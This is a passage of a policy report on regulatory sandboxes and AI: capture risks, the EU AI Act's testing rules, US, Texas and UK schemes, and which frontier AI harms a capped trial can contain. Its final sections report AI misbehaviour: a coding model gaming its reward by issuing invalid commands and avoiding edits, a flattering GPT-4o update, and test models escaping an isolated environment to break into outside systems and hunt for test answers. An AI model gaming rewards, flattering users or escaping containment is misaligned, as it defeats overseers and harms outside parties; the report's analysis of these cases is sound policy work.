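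Finally, regulators might learn as much from giving advice as from running a sandbox. Allen relies on the 2019 report by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and its United Nations partners, which found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. An advice office costs less, can help any firm and doesn't require the regulator to relax any rules.

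This is a good argument for ordinary financial products, where the question is often which licence a firm needs, but a weaker one for learning systems. A regulator can't find out by talking to a firm how its lending model will behave after a year of retraining on the results of its own decisions, because the firm doesn't know either. The regulator could instead monitor systems that are already lawfully in use, such as a bank's fraud model. That would not have worked for Doctronic's prescription renewals, which could not begin until Utah agreed not to treat them as unlicensed practice.

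### An official seal

*Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (Brown and Piroska, 2021) criticizes sandboxes as "riskwashing". The term is modeled on "greenwashing" and means that a regulator makes a product seem safer through activities that only superficially resemble a real risk assessment.

Brown and Piroska give three reasons. A trial on a few selected customers can't show what a product would do to the financial system if millions of people used it. The regulator and the firm talk largely in private, so outsiders can't easily check what they agreed. And the sandbox team helps shape the product's risks, so it can't judge them independently afterwards. When Brown and Piroska sent the FCA's sandbox team detailed questions, the team declined to answer and referred them to its website.

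They base their argument on the sandbox's design and on published documents, and don't show that any product was riskier than its customers believed. There is better evidence that other people treat admission to a sandbox as a recommendation, as British investors apparently did.

More of this evidence comes from *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a draft chapter of a doctoral dissertation by Fahy, who interviewed 21 British fintech firms, including 15 that had taken part in the FCA's sandbox. Some firms gained credibility with potential partners just by being admitted. In other cases, FCA staff introduced a firm to a partner or spoke to the partner on its behalf. Such help is valuable to a start-up that no bank will deal with, but it comes very close to the regulator promoting the firm.

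In the order ending Upstart's no-action letter, the CFPB wrote that it "has never endorsed Upstart's model" and warned that the public could misread the letter, according to Banking Dive.

An official seal can also hurt firms that don't have one. *The Sandbox Paradox*, by Knight and Mitchell, argues that sandboxes may be unfair to the participants' competitors. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026), by the campaign group Public Citizen, goes much further and calls the sandbox a "convenient mechanism for evading compliance" with consumer protection and other laws. That seems too strong for the FCA's scheme, which relied mainly on limited licences and left firms liable to their customers. The fear is more reasonable where a sandbox is easy to enter and weakly supervised. Responsible AI UK's response to a consultation on a British AI sandbox cites a 2025 paper by Kwok and Taeihagh,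 which warns that firms may exploit such schemes and that the trials may bring little public benefit.

### The case for close contact

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, defended AI sandboxes on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2023. He argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary legislation, and that regulators and firms can develop better rules by working together. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act at the time. The proposal dated from April 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT appeared, so it was already outdated in some ways.

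On this view, a regulator that keeps its distance from firms avoids one kind of mistake but makes others, because it learns about new products too late. Another study of the FCA's sandbox, *Fostering regulator-innovator collaboration at the frontline*, also argues that regulators of new technology are more effective when they collaborate with firms. It adds that innovative firms are often small, inexperienced and mistrustful, so the regulator has to win them over.

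Ringe accepts that a sandbox needs enough staff with the right expertise. Allen agrees that expertise matters, since officials without it are likely to defer to the firm. But they disagree about whether a regulator can work closely with a firm to learn from it without becoming invested in its success.

A supervised trial can also produce records that an ordinary launch would not. Doctronic's trial required doctors to review the AI's decisions, and they flagged 13 renewals. In an ordinary launch, the company might never have paid for those reviews. But a sandbox doesn't guarantee useful records. The FCA's 2017 review, for example, gave no total for complaints or losses.

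Regulators say they learn from these trials. In the FCA's *Innovation insights*, senior staff write that working with firms helps them see more clearly where safeguards may need to change. The FCA also says earlier trials helped it develop its approach to cryptoassets, and several firms Fahy interviewed said their trials had informed its position on particular products. But Fahy warns that officials may treat a trial like a scientific experiment when its participants are not representative, so regulators could be too confident about what they have learned.

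### Who sets the terms?

Fahy's interviews are the closest thing to direct evidence on capture in the FCA's sandbox, and they point both ways.

Firms found the FCA unwilling to compromise on actual rules, whereas a captured regulator would presumably have been easier to deal with. Several thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than applying for an ordinary licence. Others learned from staff that their product would trigger complicated requirements, so they redesigned it.

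The details were much more open to negotiation. The FCA sets fairly general principles, and a firm has to propose how its product will meet them. One firm described writing the plan, the test cases and the list of risks for a product that had no precedent. FCA staff gave broad guidance but rarely a definite answer. Firms therefore wrote much of the standard that the FCA applied to them. Fahy notes that regulators had similarly let firms work out the detailed requirements for new financial products, which contributed to the 2008 crisis.

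This would matter even more for a learning system. A firm that drafts its own stopping rule could define a serious mistake so narrowly that the rule would almost never apply. The regulator might accept that definition because nobody had offered another, even if it had no wish to help the firm.

Firms also trusted the FCA's innovation staff more than the rest of the agency. They described enforcement staff as much less open to new technology, and some firms were nervous about going back to the FCA after their trial. The innovation staff may have absorbed the firms' outlook, but the two groups also do different jobs, which could explain the difference. Interviews with firms can't separate these explanations.

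There was also a sign of capture by established companies outside the sandbox. Several sandbox firms complained that they had to give customers documents on paper. They believed that the law didn't require this and that the FCA was reluctant to challenge a custom that suited established companies. If they were right, the FCA was protecting those companies from the start-ups in the sandbox, which is closer to Stigler's original theory than to Allen's.

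Fahy spoke only to small and medium-sized firms and did not interview any FCA staff. A firm that had received lenient treatment would have little reason to mention it.

None of these studies measures capture directly. Cornelli and colleagues, for example, measured firms' access to capital, survival and patenting. Allen concluded in 2025 that such research does not show how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly. To test for capture directly, outside reviewers could re-decide a sample of the agency's past cases without knowing which firms had been in the sandbox. If the agency had been more lenient than the reviewers mainly towards sandbox firms, that would be strong evidence of capture.

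Payactiv's case shows that an agency can turn against a firm it has admitted. The CFPB approved the company's product in December 2020, giving it temporary protection from liability under a federal lending law (CFPB (2022)). Eighteen months later, the agency's enforcement division warned Payactiv that it might end the approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022). But by then the CFPB had new leaders, who had already called the programme ineffective and had much less reason than its founders to be embarrassed by its failures.

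### Remedies

Regulators have tried most of the obvious remedies in some form, though nobody has shown that any of them reduces capture in a sandbox.

Allen notes that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing firms, but the FCA publishes its entry criteria. Publishing results is less common. Firms that fail in the FCA's sandbox don't have to explain publicly what went wrong, so rivals and foreign regulators can't learn from it. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to report each year on their AI sandboxes, including any incidents. But there was little to report in May 2026, because only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

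An outside evaluator of Britain's AI Airlock found that participants were largely satisfied. Participants' satisfaction is a poor test for regulatory capture, because firms would probably also be satisfied with a captured regulator. To detect capture, an evaluator needs access to the case files and the freedom to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

An agency can also separate the people who help firms from those who judge them. In Payactiv's case, the CFPB's enforcement division judged the firm. The officer who helped design a trial of a learning system could hand the results to a colleague, who would decide whether to extend the trial. That colleague would need time to learn about the product from scratch. Firms might also be less candid with the officer if they knew that everything they said would reach the colleague.

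Brown and Piroska recommend giving more people the power to block a decision. They point out that consumer groups could comment on the FCA's sandbox only when invited, and only after the FCA had designed it. Utah's medical board gained some influence after it objected to Doctronic's trial, but it has no veto and doesn't directly represent patients. British cities have more power, since a taxi-like pilot of self-driving cars needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The consent requirement protects residents who never agreed to take part. But existing taxi firms could also lobby the authority to refuse, so a veto could lead to the older kind of capture, by established firms.

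Making reviewers' pay independent of the firm is simpler. The doctors who first checked Doctronic's renewals worked for the company, and Utah now requires two independent doctors in the first stage of new trials. The state could better protect their independence by choosing the doctors itself and paying them from a fee charged to each firm. It could also have company and independent doctors review the same renewals without seeing each other's answers, which would show whether the company's doctors had been too lenient.

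Choosing firms by lottery would be a bigger change. The FCA, the MHRA and Utah all selected their entrants, while Australia admitted any firm that met its conditions. A regulator could reject unsafe or unprepared applicants, then fill the places at random from the rest. It would have less of its reputation at stake, because it would not have judged the chosen firms better than the other eligible ones. Investors would also have less reason to treat a place as a sign of quality.

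A lottery would also give researchers a fair comparison group. If 100 of the 146 applicants to the FCA's first two cohorts had qualified and the FCA had picked its 50 entrants from them at random, economists could have compared those firms with the 50 turned away without arguing about whether the sandbox firms were stronger to begin with. But officials could grow attached even to a firm that got in by chance, so a separate team would still have to judge the results.

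## What do current AI sandbox laws allow?

The law behind a sandbox determines whether the regulator may pick firms by lottery or leave the final judgement to a separate team. The EU's AI Act is probably the most detailed such law for AI. Its heaviest requirements fall on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Once those requirements apply, a firm will have to complete a conformity assessment, showing that its system meets them, before it can sell the system.

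The Act gives firms two ways to try a system on real people before that point. A firm can join a sandbox run by a public authority (Articles 57 to 59) or run its own test outside a sandbox (Articles 60 and 61).

### The EU sandbox

The firm and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which sets the trial's objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. If the trial includes real-world testing, the plan must also describe where the test will happen, who will take part and how the firm will monitor it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 57* (text as amended in July 2026). Joining is voluntary, and firms can bring any innovative AI system, whether or not it is high-risk.

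A firm that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act. This protection covers another law only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on compliance. For example, a bank that tests a credit-scoring system without the consumer protection authority's involvement could still be fined under consumer law.

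The firm also remains liable for any damage the trial does to other people. The protection is therefore close to the FCA's no-enforcement letter.

Under the Act, any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during a trial must be reduced. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the trial temporarily or permanently. This is weaker than a stopping rule because the authority has to decide during the trial whether a risk is significant and whether a remedy might work, and a firm that wants to continue can keep proposing remedies. The authority could avoid this dispute by writing a threshold for suspension into the sandbox plan, but the Act doesn't require one.

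At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. The bodies that later assess the system must take the report "positively into account", which should speed up the conformity assessment. The public can read the report only if the firm and the authority both agree, and the European Commission needs the firm's agreement to see it. A firm whose trial went badly can therefore keep the details private, as it can in the FCA's sandbox. But the authority must publish an annual report or a summary of one.

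### Testing outside a sandbox

The conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* apply only to high-risk systems. A firm must send a testing plan to the national authority that polices products on the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Australia's financial sandbox also treats 30 days of silence as permission.

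A test can last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. The firm must report any serious incident and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly.

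Participants must give informed consent. The firm must first tell them the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* sets out. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the firm to delete their personal data. Consent is not required for police work if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not have any negative effect on participants, and the firm must delete their data afterwards.

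Informed consent is harder to obtain when the system changes during the test. Somebody who agrees to test one version in January may be using a later one by June, so the firm should explain at the start that the system will learn and what it will learn from. Participants can withdraw their consent, but under the EU AI Act this doesn't affect "the activities already carried out". If a model has already learned from a participant's data, the Act doesn't clearly require the firm to retrain it without that data.

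The most unusual condition is that a firm can test a system only if people can effectively reverse and disregard its predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer can reverse the decision as long as it notices before filling the job. The condition would be much harder to meet for an AI telephone service that tells injured callers whether to go to hospital, because withdrawing bad advice wouldn't undo the harm to a caller who had spent the night at home with internal bleeding. Read strictly, the condition would keep many of the most dangerous medical uses out of these tests.

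Neither route sets a numerical limit on harm, so a firm could test a hiring tool on 200 applicants or on 200,000. If the tool wrongly rejected one applicant in 100, the smaller test would harm two people and the larger 2,000. The authority can object to the larger test when it reads the plan, but if it is too busy to reply within 30 days, the test may go ahead by default.

In July 2026 the EU also let member states allow tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, national rules for these tests must include the conditions on consent, time limits and liability, but the list leaves out reversibility. The omission is understandable, since a car's decision to brake too late can't be reversed, but it removes a safeguard where mistakes can kill. The consent requirement may not help much either, because the Act defines the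 subject of a test as a person who participates in it, and a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car might not count.

### Does the Act waive any rule?

Scholars disagree about whether the Act waives any of its requirements for firms in a sandbox. It doesn't give authorities a general power to suspend them, and its outright bans still apply to real-world tests. But three of its provisions have some of the same effects as a waiver.

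The first is the protection from fines. A rule is less of a burden when the regulator can't punish a firm for breaking it, even though the firm still has to work towards meeting it.

Under the Act's definitions, a real-world test that meets all the conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market. A firm must complete the conformity assessment before it puts a system on the market, so it can test first and complete the assessment later. The firm doesn't need a waiver for the test because the requirement doesn't yet apply.

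Article 59 of the EU AI Act comes closest to an actual exemption. It lets firms in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The firm must be developing one of several kinds of system in the public interest, and anonymous or synthetic data must be insufficient. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes one condition as particularly challenging: the processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data is used.

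That condition is a serious obstacle for a learning system. A hospital could use Article 59 to train a model on old patient records, but not to let the model change those patients' treatment and then learn from the results. That would require another legal basis, such as consent.

*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask only which obligations the Act relaxes, because the Act builds a whole system for experiments that affects where they happen, whose knowledge counts and who bears the uncertainty. I think this is right about the Act as a whole, but a firm deciding whether to join a sandbox will still want to know what it may do there that it couldn't do elsewhere.

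According to the same article, the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, but not real-world testing. A firm can't avoid the Act by calling its product a "beta". This boundary already matters because incidents inside AI laboratories are the Act's first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

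### What the Act requires of learning systems

The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the definition covers frozen systems as well as learning ones. Two later articles deal with high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on the market.

Article 15 requires the maker to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs (feedback loops), and to take measures against any loops that remain. The Act lets the maker choose the measures. For example, a lender could make loans to a random sample of the people its model would refuse, but even a twelve-month test under Article 60 would end long before a five-year loan did.

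Under Article 43, a maker normally has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the maker decided on it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

This is similar to a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for an American medical device, but the FDA reviews a PCCP before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit-scoring and hiring tools, do the conformity assessment themselves. A firm can therefore write the list of permitted changes, choose the tests and approve the list without outside review. Article 43 also sets no limit on how far performance may decline over a series of planned changes, so it doesn't prevent bio-creep.

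A sandbox could fill this gap. The firm could include its planned changes in the sandbox plan, make several of them during the trial and let the authority see whether the tests caught the bad ones. The exit report could then cover how the firm updates the system as well as the system itself. Article 57 doesn't require any of this, or even the version number of the system tested, but nothing in it prevents this.

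### A later start

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Member states now have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up their AI sandboxes.

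The requirements for high-risk systems also have new start dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The first date is only four months after the deadline for countries to open their sandboxes. If a country opens its sandbox on the day of the deadline, a firm that immediately starts a six-month trial will finish two months after the rules it was preparing for take effect.

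Until those dates, a sandbox has less to offer, because firms can sell many high-risk systems without meeting the requirements. Cuatrecasas explains that if a firm lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model afterward without meeting the full requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Firms may therefore launch early and then avoid improvements. Whether a learning system keeps this exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

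Authorities also lack agreed standards for judging trials. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI appeared that month and the others were still in development. The first standard covers a firm's quality management, not how well its AI system performs.

### Rules for choosing firms

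The Commission adopted detailed rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons for them. Authorities will choose firms based on the legal problem each project raises, how much the regulator could learn, the benefit to the public, and how new and how mature the project is. Rejected applicants can appeal. These rules leave little room for a lottery, except perhaps between applicants that score equally well.

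Small firms generally take part for free, and authorities may charge other firms the actual cost of the service. Authorities have three months to decide on an application, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*.

The Commission also made clear that leaving a sandbox does not mean a system is approved for sale or presumed to comply with the Act. This is a useful precaution because investors may take admission to a sandbox as a mark of quality.

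The rules are partly a response to the risk that standards will differ between countries. Marcelin warned in April 2026 that some authorities would have more resources than others, and that firms might seek out the less stringent sandboxes. Common selection criteria and templates should help, but they don't provide the engineers a small authority needs to question a firm's results. The Commission expects countries to recognise each other's sandbox results, which would make a lenient sandbox more attractive.

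The final Omnibus also allows but doesn't require the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI) to open an EU-wide sandbox. In January 2026, when the law was still a proposal, CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) projected that the sandbox would operate from 2028.

Small firms would get priority, but few may qualify. The sandbox would mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It would also cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model would usually have to apply to a national sandbox instead.

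### Spain's rehearsal

Spain set up a trial before the deadline, through a royal decree of November 2023. Firms applied the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 12 such systems before the requirements became binding. Spain later published compliance guides that drew on the trial.

Spain's trial was closer to a rehearsal than to the FCA's trials. Spain did not need to waive the high-risk requirements because they did not yet apply to anyone. The trial could show where firms found the requirements confusing or expensive. It was much less suited to showing whether the requirements protect the public, which would take a comparison with similar systems that did not follow them. Twelve systems across several fields would also be too few to measure rare harms.

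### The Council's recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in every field, including AI. They accepted that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the recommendation also encourages countries to set conditions on who can enter, who is liable and how a product reaches the market afterwards, and to have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm.

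The recommendation isn't binding, and it doesn't let a country suspend the AI Act. Still, *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's September proposal for it as more than administrative coordination, calling it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If many national trials need an exemption from the same rule, that would be some evidence that the rule needs changing. South Korea's experience suggests that there should also be a deadline for changing it.

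### America's SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach to the EU's. It would let AI companies apply for waivers from specific federal regulations. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to a total of ten.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. The agency responsible for a rule would first consider the request to waive it, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. For example, if a company's evidence was weak and the FDA therefore refused to waive a rule for its AI system that adjusts drug doses, the final decision could pass to a small policy office that doesn't review medical products.

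Cruz argues that outdated rules keep useful AI off the market and that the United States needs to move quickly to stay ahead of China. Companies would have to explain the risks and how they planned to reduce them, and rules outside the waiver would still apply. Cruz's argument has some merit. An agency that is blamed for every accident but gets little credit for useful products may well refuse waivers too often, and an appeal can correct that.

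The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to the bill, which does seem badly suited to learning systems. A company that retrained its model every quarter could release 40 versions during a ten-year waiver, and regulators could learn very little about the last version from the evidence in the first application. The appeal is also one-sided if it corrects refusals but not careless approvals. A fairer version would let an independent body review both.

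### Texas and Britain

Texas has a sandbox programme under an AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Each trial needs approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from any agency whose rules the firm wants waived. A trial can last 36 months, or longer if there is good reason. During the trial, the state can't punish the firm for breaking a waived rule. The AI law's own bans still apply, including those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

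Participants must report quarterly on the system's performance, its risks and consumer feedback. A firm that retrains monthly would release about three versions between reports, so the department would need results for each version to notice a bad one. Utah also relaxes state rules for individual companies, but its contract with Doctronic initially ran for only 12 months.

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which regulators could temporarily switch off or adjust particular rules for AI trials across the economy. The lab would not be allowed to change some protections, such as fundamental rights and workers' rights. The government asked whether a central body or the individual regulators should run the lab, and expected to need new legislation. The FCA's AI Live Testing, by contrast, already runs under existing law.

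| | EU sandbox | EU test outside a sandbox | US SANDBOX Act (bill) | Texas | UK AI Growth Lab (2025 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Firms with innovative AI that an authority selects | Firms with high-risk AI and an approved plan | AI companies that win a waiver | Firms approved by the state | Firms with approved AI trials |
| What is waived | No named rule, but no fines for good-faith participants | No named rule, but the test doesn't count as a sale | Specific federal regulations | Specific state rules, but not the AI law's bans | Specific regulations, with some off limits |
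| Numeric harm cap | None | None | None | None | None proposed |
| Duration | Set in the plan | 6 months, plus 6 more | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | 36 months, extendable | Temporary, with no fixed length |
| Liability | Firm liable for damage | Firm liable for damage | Rules outside the waiver still apply | No state penalties for breaking a waived rule | Not settled |
| Publication | Exit report only if both sides agree; annual reports or summaries | Registration details private unless the firm consents | Annual report to Congress | Annual report to the legislature | Not settled |

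All five laws leave the size of a trial to whoever approves it. Australia's A$5 million limit for financial trials shows that a legislature can set a number in advance, though this is easier for money than for medical advice or job applications. A simple alternative would be to require every plan to state the largest number of people the system may affect before the next review, and to restart the count whenever the firm makes an unplanned change.

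## Which harms from frontier AI can a capped trial contain?

Capping the number of people in a trial contains a harm only if the harm grows with that number. Harms from loans, prescriptions and taxi rides fit this condition fairly well. Those from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) fit it less well, because the same model can draft a letter for one customer and help another break into a company's network. Developers also keep training these models on how people use them.

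### How frontier models learn from use

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models. After a base model's first, very large round of training, developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. One signal comes from users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

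In just under a year, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. That made GPT-4o a periodic learning system. Its weights stayed frozen between updates, and each update added training to a finished base model.

The coding tool Cursor has learned much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trained Composer, its coding model, on the reactions of live users. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from people using the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. The company then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

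A comparison between versions of Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

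Every weight can change during this process, so no part of Composer's learned behaviour is fixed. Only the starting point stays the same, as Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5 model.

Memory across sessions, by contrast, changes a chatbot's answers while its weights stay frozen.

At one version every five hours, a six-month trial could include almost 900 versions. Each would still get enough use for a fault that affects one edit in 1,000 to show up quickly. Faults that take longer than five hours to notice are a bigger problem. If Composer writes code with a security hole that nobody finds for three months, hundreds of newer versions will have followed the one responsible.

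Live training also gives a model new ways to score well without doing the job. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second problem when monitoring showed the model making fewer and fewer edits.

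Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users, because people trying to get work done object to faults that a benchmark can miss. This is persuasive for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less so for faults that users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by the next day it had reached all users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

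The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User memory made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

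Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this, and it released the update because the users' response was positive.

Staff watched the early signals for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

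### Would a smaller release have caught it?

OpenAI had already run something like a capped trial, and the update passed. A larger sample would not have changed the result, because the trial measured the wrong thing. The company judged such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just added those clicks to the model's training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the clicks makes the model flatter more, which also raises its score on a test based on them.

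A capped release with a better measure would probably have caught the fault, which was common enough not to need the huge samples that rare harms require. If the model endorsed a bad idea in one of every 20 conversations where somebody proposed one, reviewers who read 250 such conversations would find about 12 examples. They could then compare these with the old version's answers to the same messages.

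A staged release would also have limited the damage while staff worked out what was wrong. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of weekly users, the update would have reached about five million people, still far more than are needed to detect a common fault.

Slower harms would have been harder to catch. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns, and this may take months to develop. A two-week trial could record that users were delighted with a chatbot but end before any of them were worse off.

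OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and in some cases to offer an early version to volunteers. The first two promises address the failure directly. Volunteers may help less, since people who sign up to try a new chatbot may be unlike the lonely or distressed users flattery is most likely to hurt.

### When fewer users means less harm

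A cap on the number of customers can contain the harm from flattery, because halving the number of people who get the bad advice would roughly halve the number who act on it. The other harms in the table don't depend on the number of customers in this way.

| Harm | Does halving the number of users halve it? | What mainly determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to individuals | Roughly | How many people receive the advice |
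| Help to a malicious user | No | What one person can do with the model |
| Theft of the model's weights | No | What the thief does with the copy |
| An agent acting outside its bounds | No | What the agent can reach |
| A fault shared by every copy | Only if copies fall too | How many copies run at once |

### One malicious user

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published new evidence on what one user could do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

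We would learn almost nothing about a rare mistake from twelve runs, but they are enough to demonstrate an ability. If the true success rate had been below 78%, the chance of all 12 succeeding would have been less than 5%.

The test conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An attacker using the public version would first have to get past the safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's cyber security agency nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

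A cap on users lowers the chance that an attacker gets in. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model to attack a company. A trial of 1,000 randomly chosen people has about a 1% chance of including such a person, whereas a release to a million people would include about ten. But the cap wouldn't reduce the damage from an attack, and attackers don't apply at random. Someone who wants to break into a bank has a stronger reason than most to apply for a trial of a powerful new model.

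Limiting how much computing each user gets could prevent a $50 attack only if the limit were low enough to stop many legitimate long tasks too. Such a limit could also mislead the regulator. AISI has found that raising limits on computing changes how capable a model appears in tests, so a model that looks harmless under a tight limit may be much more capable once the limit is lifted.

### Weights outside the maker's control

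A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's accounts, filters or limits. A trial with 200 customers needs the same files on its servers as a service with 200 million, and capping the number of customers does not change how well the maker protects those files.

Whether a theft would matter depends partly on what people can already download. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. On that evidence, a thief would gain a head start of several months over people using open models. But AISI warned that the finding can't be used to predict whether open models will match the larger jumps some closed models have made since.

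Safeguards built into a model's weights may not survive a theft either. AISI studied biological AI models whose makers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The method worked well at first, but further training could undo some of the protection. A thief with the weights could do that training in private.

### Agents outside their bounds

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability with some of their safeguards turned off. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, then searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

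One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The prototype had no customers, so even a customer cap of zero would not have prevented that damage.

OpenAI also found that its own training might have encouraged this behaviour. Axios reports that in one run, agents got into the habit of looking for and exploiting weak points in the systems around them. The lesson is similar to Cursor's, but Composer's tricks spoiled a score, while these agents got into another company's systems.

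OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

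The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. A rule that stops a trial at the first serious harm would not have been triggered during those three months.

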